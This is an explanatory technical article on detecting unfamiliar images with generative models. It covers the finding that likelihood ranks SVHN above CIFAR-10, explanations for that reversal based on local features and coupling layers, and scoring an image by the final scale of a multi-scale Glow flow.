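# Detecting novel images with the upper levels of hierarchical generative models

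## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar images, and how it fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and all others are OOD. One long-standing approach for images uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training images and estimates how likely a new image is. In 2018 researchers reported that such models can assign higher likelihoods to plainly foreign images than to their training data. One response is to keep the generative model but score images using only its upper levels, which researchers expect to reflect the objects in an image more than its pixel texture. Hierarchical variational autoencoders and multi-scale normalizing flows both have such levels.

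### Why a system needs a novelty score

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten labels to any picture. The label is usually right for pictures like the training data but unreliable for others, and the classifier's confidence is a poor warning of this. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier result in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence. A safer system would decline to label unfamiliar pictures. To do so, it needs a novelty score that is high for unfamiliar pictures and a threshold above which it gives no label.

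One could get the score by training a second classifier to separate familiar from novel images, but this requires examples of the novel ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, call this requirement a severe flaw where anomalies are rare, as seizures are in medical data, or where an adversary invents them later. One could also derive the score from the original classifier, but they object that a classifier may discard most of the image. In their contrived example, a network solves its task perfectly from the first pixel alone, so it would return confident answers on any images whose first pixels had the same statistics.

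A generative model avoids both problems because it trains only on familiar images, needs no labels and accounts for every pixel. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the density of a network's training inputs and distrusting its output wherever that density is low, reasoning that the network had too few examples there to learn anything reliable. His proposal looked practical for images too once deep generative models could produce convincing photographs.

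### Likelihood and bits per dimension

A generative model defines a density $p(x)$ over images, where $x$ is the list of all the pixel values in one image. This literature calls the density at a particular image that image's likelihood. The likelihood is not a probability, which would require integrating the density over a region of images, but a higher likelihood does mean that the model puts more probability near that image. The obvious novelty score is therefore the negative log-likelihood.

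Pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model that assigns them a continuous density can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating that density in ever thinner spikes at those numbers (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015, *A note on the evaluation of generative models*). The standard precaution is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The average log-likelihood of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the average log-probability of the original ones. With its sign reversed and in base 2, that log-probability is the average number of bits per image that a lossless compressor built on the model would need.

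Larger images need more bits, so researchers divide by the number of input values $d$ and report bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = \frac{-\log p(x)}{d \,\log 2}$$

A lower score means the image is more likely under the model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, each of which takes eight bits to store uncompressed. A model that assigned the same probability to every possible image would score exactly 8 bits per value.

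### The VAE and its hierarchical form

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, generates an image in two steps. It draws a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers that never appears in the data, from a simple prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder then turns $z$ into a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over images. The likelihood of an image is an integral over every $z$ that might have produced it, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and for images that integral is out of computational reach. So a VAE has another network, the encoder, which supplies an approximate posterior $q(z \mid x)$: a distribution over the values of $z$ that could plausibly lie behind the given image. Training maximises a quantity that one can compute, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, written $\mathcal{L}$:

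$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]$$

In novelty detection the ELBO, or a tighter bound that averages over many samples of $z$, stands in for the log-likelihood.

A hierarchical VAE replaces the single latent variable with a stack, $z_1$ to $z_L$, in which $z_1$ is nearest the pixels and $z_L$ is the most abstract. Generation runs from the top down:

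$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(x \mid z_1)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)\cdots p(z_{L-1} \mid z_L)\,p(z_L)$$

Each factor $p(z_i \mid z_{i+1})$ is a conditional prior, the model's prediction for one level given the level above. Higher levels usually hold fewer numbers. The three-level model in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021), trained on small pictures of clothing, has 1,568 numbers in $z_1$, 16 in $z_2$ and 8 in $z_3$.

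Inference, the passage from an image to its latent variables, can run in either direction. Bottom-up inference computes $z_1$ from the image, $z_2$ from $z_1$, and so on to the top:

$$q(z \mid x) = q(z_1 \mid x)\,q(z_2 \mid z_1)\cdots q(z_L \mid z_{L-1})$$

Top-down inference computes $z_L$ from the image first and then descends in the same order as generation:

$$q(z \mid x) = q(z_L \mid x)\,q(z_{L-1} \mid z_L)\cdots q(z_1 \mid z_2)$$

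In practice, the lower steps of top-down inference also receive features computed from the image; otherwise all the information in $z_1$ would have to pass through the narrow top layer. Top-down models are easier to train, but Havtorn and colleagues chose bottom-up inference for their simpler model because it makes the top variable depend on all the variables below it. They suspect that this dependence helps the top variable capture what a picture shows, but they leave the question open.

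### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the average of $\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ over draws $x$ from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

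With it the ELBO splits into two readable parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first part rewards the decoder for reconstructing the image from its latent code, and the second penalizes codes that stray from the prior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between $\log p(x)$ and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is exactly the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood.

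The formal argument for using likelihood as a novelty score rests on the same quantity. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of the training images. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$ equals the model's average negative log-likelihood minus the entropy of $p^*$, which training cannot change. Maximising likelihood therefore brings the model as close to the true distribution as it can get. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) spell out the inference that people drew from this: a well-trained model approximates the true density, and foreign images lie where that density is low, so they should receive low likelihood.

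### Normalizing flows

A VAE yields only a bound, which leaves room for the suspicion that any odd result comes from a loose one. Normalizing flows remove that doubt because their likelihood is exact. A flow needs just two ingredients, as Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, put it: a simple base distribution and a series of invertible transformations. Together the transformations make up one function $f$ that turns an image into a code $z = f(x)$ of the same size, and the inverse of $f$ turns any code back into an image. The change-of-variables formula gives the density:

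$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the code under the base distribution, usually a Gaussian. The second corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubled a single number, it would map an interval of width one to an interval of width two, so the density at $x$ would have to be twice the density at the code to conserve total probability. The determinant gives the equivalent factor for thousands of dimensions.

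The formula is practical only if $f$ is easy to invert and its Jacobian determinant is easy to compute. Flows for images meet both conditions by using coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, leaves one half unchanged, and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other. To invert the layer, one recomputes the scales and shifts from the unchanged half and undoes them. The log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Glow, which Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal introduced in 2018, stacks many coupling layers and mixes the image's channels between them. It is also a multi-scale flow, which means that at regular intervals it sets part of the code aside and continues transforming only the rest.

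Autoregressive models, of which PixelCNN is the usual example, also give an exact likelihood. They predict each pixel value from the ones before it and multiply the predicted probabilities together.

### How researchers grade a detector

The usual measure of a novelty score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the detector tends to rank familiar images as more novel. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods, but computing it requires a collection of images to represent the novel ones. Operators of a deployed system have no such collection, so they can only set the threshold from familiar images, for instance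 by choosing how many false alarms they will tolerate.

The difficulty of the test depends on the choice of image collections. In far-distribution tests, the novel images differ plainly from the training images. The standard pair is CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers at the same size. In near-distribution tests, the novel images resemble the training images in style but show new classes. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes. One would expect any sensible score to pass the far tests before it could pass the near ones.

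### House numbers score as more familiar than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this expectation with Glow. They trained a version small enough for one graphics processor on CIFAR-10. It fitted its data respectably, reaching 3.46 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, against 3.35 for the full-sized original. On the SVHN house numbers, which were not in its training data, it scored 2.39. Fewer bits per dimension mean higher likelihood, so by this measure the house numbers are more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs, even those in the training set, which scored 3.39.

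The gap of just over one bit per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so the density at a typical house number is around $2^{3300}$ times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives them 2.06 bits per value, only a third of a bit better than the model trained on CIFAR-10.

SVHN's higher likelihoods are not an accident. They are not due to a few extreme images, because the histogram of SVHN likelihoods as a whole lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 one. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, and the gap hardly changed.

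The same reversal occurred with other images. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of grey thumbnails of clothing, gave its own test images 2.96 bits per dimension and handwritten digits from MNIST 1.83. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their training data. The ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher likelihoods than its training data too. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in a VAE and a PixelCNN, so the exact likelihoods of flows neither cause it nor prevent it.

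Xiao and colleagues later trained all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and scored them on the same four sets of images. Their models differ from the earlier ones in size and training, so the absolute scores differ too.

| Test images (bits per dimension) | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Images of constant pixel value | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
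| Random noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

All three models assign higher likelihood to house numbers (SVHN) than to the photographs, and higher still to blank images. The VAE has the smallest gap between the house numbers and the photographs, about half a bit compared with more than one bit for the other two models. Even so, its likelihood detects SVHN with an AUROC of only 16.1%, far worse than chance. All three models assign very low likelihood to noise, and Glow and PixelCNN need more bits to encode it than storing the raw pixels would take.

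Nalisnick and colleagues are credited with first reporting the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal, but Choi and colleagues found it independently at about the same time. Their Glow model detected SVHN with an AUROC of 7.5%, meaning that a random house number got a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph more than nine times in ten. The same likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from shrunken ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 93.8%, from celebrity faces with 75.6% and from pure noise with 100%. For CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, the AUROC was 50.6%, no better than chance.

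The reversal does not occur when the training and test datasets are swapped. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, the photographs received lower likelihoods than the house numbers, as Bishop's proposal requires. A Glow trained on MNIST digits likewise gave lower likelihoods to clothing. Havtorn and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a hierarchical VAE. Its likelihood bound detected SVHN with an AUROC of 8.3% when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, and detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.2% when it was trained on SVHN. Reversing the rule to treat high likelihood as a sign of novelty would therefore fail on the pairs where the original rule works, and it would also accept noise as familiar. Any explanation of the reversal must account for this asymmetry. Researchers disagree about the cause, with some holding that local features common to most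 images dominate the likelihood and others that a density should not be used for this purpose at all.

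## The view that shared local features swamp the likelihood

Photographs of different objects share many local features. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, most surfaces are smooth, and edges take up little of the picture. A model that has learned these regularities can compress pictures of objects it has never seen. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, call these regularities the domain prior and argue that they supply most of the likelihood of any natural image, so the object in the picture hardly affects the score. They add that the architecture contributes too, because convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows, favour local features.

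This would explain why the reversal runs in only one direction. SVHN's house numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a model that gives smoother images higher likelihoods scores them higher whichever collection it trained on. After training on SVHN, that ranking happens to be correct. Blank images are smoother still and score highest, while noise has no smoothness and scores lowest. Havtorn and colleagues add that a model trained on varied photographs has to learn varied local features, which also cover simpler pictures, while a model trained on simple pictures learns no such extra features. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that the failure is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the novel ones.

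### Crude local statistics reproduce the ranking

If local features dominate, a score built only from local features should rank images much as Glow does. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a very simple one from the difference between each pixel's value and the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, collecting these differences in a 100-bin histogram. The histograms for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small photographs, all centre on zero and overlap heavily. SVHN's has the tallest peak because its images are the smoothest.

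They then scored each image by looking up the density of every pixel's difference and adding the logarithms. The sum is not a proper likelihood, and it reflects no structure more than three pixels wide. Even so, its ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10 images had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. This was true for Glows trained on CIFAR-10, on SVHN and on Tiny Images.

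A second test cut each 32×32 image into sixteen 8×8 patches, used a small Glow to score each patch independently, and added the scores. This method cannot capture relationships between patches, such as a wheel in one belonging with a windscreen in another, yet its ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the full Glow's.

These correlations leave little for large-scale structure to explain, but they do not show that Glow fails to model it. Total scores vary by thousands of bits between images, so an object-related signal of a few dozen bits could be present with little effect on the ranking. Level-based scores depend on the model capturing such a signal, even if it is too small to show in the total.

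### Content can change while the likelihood stays put

In a further experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated what a picture shows from its texture by combining the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The amplitudes largely set how smooth or busy the image is, while the phases set where the edges lie, and so what a person recognises. The hybrids therefore look like the images that supplied the phases. But when a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored the hybrids, their likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

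In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) in effect ran the converse test, keeping the content and disturbing the texture. They added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, with a standard deviation of less than two grey levels out of 255, which raised the pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027. SVHN's likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which had been higher than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, fell below them.

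The result also counts against an earlier explanation by Nalisnick and colleagues, who approximated the log-likelihood around an average image and concluded that SVHN scores high because its pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's. With the noise added, SVHN's pixel values still varied less (0.05027 against 0.06262), but SVHN now scored lower than CIFAR-10.

Even the choice of training set makes surprisingly little difference. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glows separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, and every pair of models ranked images with a correlation above 0.96. For convolutional Glows trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST the figure was 0.85. They also measured how much a model gains by specialising:

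| Images scored (bits per dimension) | Glow trained on Tiny Images | Glow trained on the images' own collection | Tiny Images Glow, then fine-tuned on that collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 |
| SVHN | 2.34 | 2.07 | 2.06 |

Specialising to CIFAR-10 improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per value, or roughly 30 to 150 bits per image. The gap between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers under the same model is over 3,000 bits. Removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images did not substantially change the results. House numbers gain more from specialising, about 0.27 bits per value, so the domain prior does not account for everything.

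### Most of the latent numbers sit at the bottom

Havtorn and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for hierarchical VAEs by counting dimensions. If the lowest latent variable stores generic detail, the decoder can rebuild foreign images about as well as familiar ones, and their clothing model did rebuild handwritten digits surprisingly well. The ELBO's reconstruction term then gives no warning, and detection rests on its KL divergence. With bottom-up inference, and writing $z_0$ for the image $x$, it splits by level:

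$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \log \frac{q(z_i \mid z_{i-1})}{p(z_i \mid z_{i+1})} + \log \frac{q(z_L \mid z_{L-1})}{p(z_L)}\right]$$

Each log-ratio is a sum over the numbers in its level, so levels with more numbers tend to contribute more. In their grey-scale clothing model, the lowest level holds 1,568 of the 1,592 latent numbers and the top level only 8. For the top level to match the lowest, each of its numbers would have to contribute, on average, 196 times as much as each number in the lowest level. The model for colour images is even more lopsided, with 32,768 numbers in $z_1$, 4,096 in $z_2$ and 32 in $z_3$.

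The count is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much information the latent numbers carry. Latent numbers whose approximate posterior equals their conditional prior add nothing to the KL divergence, however many there are. A large term also affects the ranking only if it varies between images.

An appendix carries the argument over to the exact likelihood, at the price of stronger assumptions. It replaces the VAE's random decoder with a deterministic one, so that each top-level code $z_L$ produces exactly one image through a chain of steps, each from a narrower level to a wider one. The change-of-variables formula then gives

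$$\log p(x) = \log p(z_L) - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \det\!\left(J_i^{\top} J_i\right)$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the step from level $i$ down to the level below. The determinant is a product with one factor for each number in level $i$, so its logarithm has 1,568 terms for the lowest step of the grey-scale model and only 16 and 8 for the others. (The appendix gives the matrix the size of the wider level, at which its determinant would be zero. The argument needs the narrower one.) To get a rate of growth, Havtorn and colleagues further assume that every entry of the Jacobians is a draw from a Gaussian. The expected volume factor then has a closed form, from which they conclude that the layers nearest the image dominate.

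They themselves call the deterministic decoder a limiting assumption. The Jacobians of a trained network also need not resemble random Gaussian matrices. A more serious limit is that the formula covers only images that the decoder can produce exactly. A hierarchy of 1,592 numbers, with eight at the top, can produce very few images, and a foreign image will almost never be among them. The appendix gives a reason to expect low-level dominance, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

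Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, fed both the same images, and correlated their features layer by layer. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. This result motivates scoring an image by its upper levels, as their likelihood ratio LLR$^{>k}$ does. It shows that later layers are less similar between models, but not that they encode objects. The correlation might also fall in the later layers of two networks trained on the same images from different starting points.

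### How a flow predicts pixels of a kind it has never seen

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to the coupling layers inside a flow. In their notation, a layer computes its shift $t$ and log-scale $s$ from the visible part of the input, $x_{\text{id}}$, and applies them to the hidden part:

$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

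Larger log-scales $s$ raise the log-likelihood, so training pushes them up. But a large $s$ also inflates the latent code, and the Gaussian base distribution gives large codes low density. A large $s$ therefore improves the likelihood overall only if $-t$ is a close estimate of the hidden pixels, because the difference that $s$ scales up is then close to zero.

If the shift in a single layer leaves an error of typical size $\sigma$, each hidden value contributes $s - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 e^{2s}$, up to a constant. This is largest at $s = -\log \sigma$, so halving the error adds $\log 2$, or one bit, per value. In this simplified picture, the gap of about one bit between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs means that the flow predicts hidden pixels about twice as accurately on house numbers. The same arithmetic would explain why faint noise lowered the likelihood of SVHN images so much.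 No network can predict noise, so adding it sets a minimum error in the smooth regions, where the error had been smallest.

Flows can make these guesses on any photograph because the hidden pixels lie next to visible ones. RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow, hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern. Both models also rearrange the image so that adjacent pixels land in different channels, and then hide some of the channels. A RealNVP trained on clothing filled in handwritten digits easily, and its scales were especially large for backgrounds and big patches of one colour. Kirichenko and colleagues also averaged a digit's latent code over 40 draws of the random pixel noise, and the digit's edges were plainly visible in the average.

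A flow can predict hidden pixels from information encoded by its earlier layers, as well as from neighbouring pixels. To remove the neighbouring pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues built a three-layer flow whose layers hid the top or bottom half of the image in turn. They trained it on images of clothing and tested it on digits. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The next two reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, although the training data could not have taught them to infer one half of a digit from the other. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second had decoded it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation. It works on any structured image, so it raises the likelihood of novel images as well as familiar ones.

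If these mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck into the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, so that they could no longer copy their input. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 numbers, a RealNVP trained on clothing gave digits much lower likelihoods than clothing, and the likelihoods of clothing did not change. On celebrity faces the same change improved the ranking, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than the faces. A masking pattern that forces information through several layers before it can return to the same region also helped only partly. Because these experiments intervene on the mechanism, they are better evidence than correlations, though they corrected the ranking only in the easier case of clothing and digits.

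### Whether the bias comes from the images or the network

Local features might dominate because all photographs share them or because the network is biased towards them. Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise the network's role and support this with a short proof. Given any bounded density and a finite set of training images, one can keep the density unchanged in a tiny ball around each training image and move the remaining probability to small regions around any chosen foreign images. The new density gives the training images the same likelihood as before and the foreign ones an arbitrarily high likelihood. Maximum likelihood alone therefore does not determine which images count as novel, and outside the training set this depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

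Flows have the capacity to tell datasets apart. A RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN separated the two cleanly. But this separation did not generalize to celebrity faces, which still received likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Trained on FashionMNIST, the fully connected model compressed clothing far worse than the convolutional one (4.8 against 2.9 bits per dimension) but detected digits much better (an AUROC of 81% against 15%). Fully connected Glows trained on clothing and on digits also no longer ranked images alike (the correlation was −0.2). The models differed in other ways too, since the fully connected one had 8 steps per scale instead of 32 and kept some of its layers frozen at random values. The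 comparison also covers only one pair of datasets. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better density model must be a better detector.

Lu and colleagues (2026) took the CIFAR-10 training image to which the full models gave the lowest density, a visually complex one, and trained new models on that image alone. Glow still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images much as the full model did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. For iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.94. For PixelCNN++ the correlation was only 0.13, apparently because it learned the particular colours and texture of its one training image.

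A model can thus prefer simple pictures without having trained on any, which fits poorly with the claim that it learns the preference from the smoothness of a whole collection. But a single image contains thousands of pairs of neighbouring pixels, which may be enough to learn to predict one from the other. Glow's architecture also plays a part. Before any training, its ranking already had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained model's, whereas the correlations for iGPT and PixelCNN++ were close to zero.

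Lu and colleagues also split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms. The ranking of CIFAR-10 images correlated at 0.9975 with the Jacobian term but at only 0.588 with the density of the latent code. This fits the account in which coupling layers give large scales to easily predicted pixels, since those scales make up the Jacobian term. Lu and colleagues say the cause of the preference remains an open problem.

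### Beyond flows and beyond photographs

Most of the evidence so far comes from flows, but the same failure appears in newer generators. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their novelty score was the model's training loss, which approximates a likelihood bound. It did decently on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model could often restore noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them, much as the VAE rebuilt digits. The researchers attribute this failure and that of the flows to a bias toward low-level detail. They also tested RealNVPs of different sizes trained on celebrity faces. Better likelihoods did not consistently improve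 detection of CIFAR-10, and past a point detection got worse.

Lu and colleagues found that a diffusion model and I-JEPA, a network that learns image features but does not generate images, both assign higher density to simpler images. They estimated I-JEPA's density from its Jacobian. Four models' rankings of the images correlated between 0.58 and 0.90 with how much JPEG compression shrinks each image. DINOv2, another feature-learning network, showed this pattern on ImageNet but not on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, a difference they attribute to the enlargement.

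A similar bias appears in recordings of brain activity, which contain no objects. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a model that gave its highest likelihoods to flat segments and very low ones to high-amplitude artefacts. Segments distorted by resampling scored higher than undistorted ones, and the most distorted of these scored highest.

Tables of measurements have no neighbouring pixels to exploit, so if the diagnosis is right, likelihood should work better on them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs on one class of events from two particle-physics datasets and treated the other class as novel. The AUROC ranged from 71% to 88%, far from perfect but always better than chance. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare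 in such data. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood also works on images when the model is given features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

Recent papers dispute the explanation more than the observations. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents low-level dominance alongside the argument that high density and high probability are different things, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents it alongside a geometric account based on the local dimension of the data. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, attributes the reversal to the entropy of the input. Kim perturbs each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar images, and shows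 that this restores the expected order of likelihoods. The order is restored even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image. In that case the comparison with the stored bank detects the novel images, and the flow's likelihood reflects only how disordered its input is. Smooth images have low entropy, so this account and the domain prior predict much the same scores. But they have different implications for a model's upper levels. If a flow responds to disorder itself, its coarser scales will separate objects only to the extent that they are less sensitive to disorder than the finer scales.

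## Scoring an image by the last scale of a flow

The exact log-likelihood of a multi-scale flow is a sum of one term per scale, so it can be used directly to separate an image's coarse content from its local detail. Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed using only the last term as a novelty score. Computing it requires one flow and no outside images for comparison, unlike the likelihood ratio they proposed in the same paper.

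### How Glow divides an image into three codes

A 32×32 colour image enters Glow as 3,072 numbers. The network first regroups them so that each 2×2 block of pixels becomes one position with 12 channels, which gives a 16×16 grid. The first scale then applies 32 rounds of operations, each of which rescales each channel, mixes the channels invertibly and applies a coupling layer. The output still has 3,072 numbers. Half of them become the code $z_1$, and only the other half, $h_1$, goes on to the second scale.

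The second scale regroups $h_1$ in the same way, applies its own 32 rounds and splits the result into $z_2$ and $h_2$. The third scale does the same to $h_2$, but no scale follows it, so its whole output becomes $z_3$.

| Scale | Grid and channels | Numbers transformed | Code it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16×16, 12 channels | 3,072 | $z_1$, 1,536 numbers |
| 2 | 8×8, 24 channels | 1,536 | $z_2$, 768 numbers |
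| 3 | 4×4, 48 channels | 768 | $z_3$, 768 numbers |

The three codes together have as many numbers as the image, and running the scales backwards recovers the image exactly. Each position in the last grid corresponds to an 8×8 patch of the image, although the coupling layers also bring in information from neighbouring patches. The training objective does not assign local detail to $z_1$ and shapes to $z_3$, so whether a flow divides them that way has to be tested empirically.

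### Splitting the log-likelihood into three terms

We write $h_0$ for the image $x$. Scale $i$ is an invertible function that maps $h_{i-1}$ to $y_i$, where $y_1 = (h_1, z_1)$, $y_2 = (h_2, z_2)$ and $y_3 = z_3$. The change-of-variables formula adds the log-density of the whole code to the log-determinant of the whole transformation, and each is a sum over the scales.

The log-density does so because the base distribution is a standard Gaussian, under which all 3,072 numbers are independent. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the log-densities of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. As for the determinant, a chain of transformations has a determinant equal to the product of those of its steps. The second scale transforms $h_1$ and leaves $z_1$ as it is, so $z_1$ contributes a factor of one to that step. The same holds for $z_1$ and $z_2$ at the third scale. Regrouping only reorders numbers, which leaves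 the absolute value of the determinant unchanged. The result is

$$\log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p_Z(z_i) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|$$

The final-scale score is the third term:

$$c_3(x) = \log p_Z(z_3) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial h_2}\right|$$

A low $c_3$ marks an image as novel. The expression is the change-of-variables formula for a small flow whose input is $h_2$, so $c_3$ is the log-density that the third scale assigns to the 768 numbers in $h_2$. Because the third scale is invertible, $z_3$ determines $h_2$ and therefore $c_3$, so two images with the same $z_3$ have the same $c_3$ however much their other codes differ.

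Many implementations of Glow do not give $z_1$ a fixed standard Gaussian. They compute its mean and standard deviation from the deeper code, so that $z_1 \sim N(f(z_2), g(z_2)^2)$, where $f$ and $g$ are small networks, and they treat $z_2$ similarly. Schirrmeister and colleagues left this step out for ease of implementation. They consider the omission harmless because the flow can learn the same thing elsewhere. If $z_1$ has that conditional distribution, then

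$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - f(z_2)}{g(z_2)}$$

has a standard Gaussian distribution. A coupling layer can do this subtraction and division itself. (Their supplement writes the shift and the scale the wrong way round.) The rewriting also leaves $c_3$ alone, since it only moves the logarithm of $g$ from the density term of $c_1$ to its determinant term.

Their Glow, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, came within 0.01 bits per dimension of the public implementation on which they based it, which includes the conditioning. But this compares only the total likelihood, to which $c_3$ contributes little. Two networks with nearly the same total could still split that total differently between scales, and Schirrmeister and colleagues did not compare $c_3$ with and without the conditioning.

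### Evidence that the last code holds the object

To see what each code controls, Schirrmeister and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number, computed $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for each with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and swapped the two $z_3$ codes. When they ran the flow backwards, each hybrid showed the object from the image that had supplied its $z_3$.

The earlier Fourier hybrids took their objects from one image and their likelihoods from the other. Here the hybrid has the same $c_3$ as the image whose object it shows. Its $c_3$ must match that of the image that supplied $z_3$, whatever $z_3$ contains, because $c_3$ depends on $z_3$ alone. The object also came from that image in the few examples displayed, but there is no count of how often this happens.

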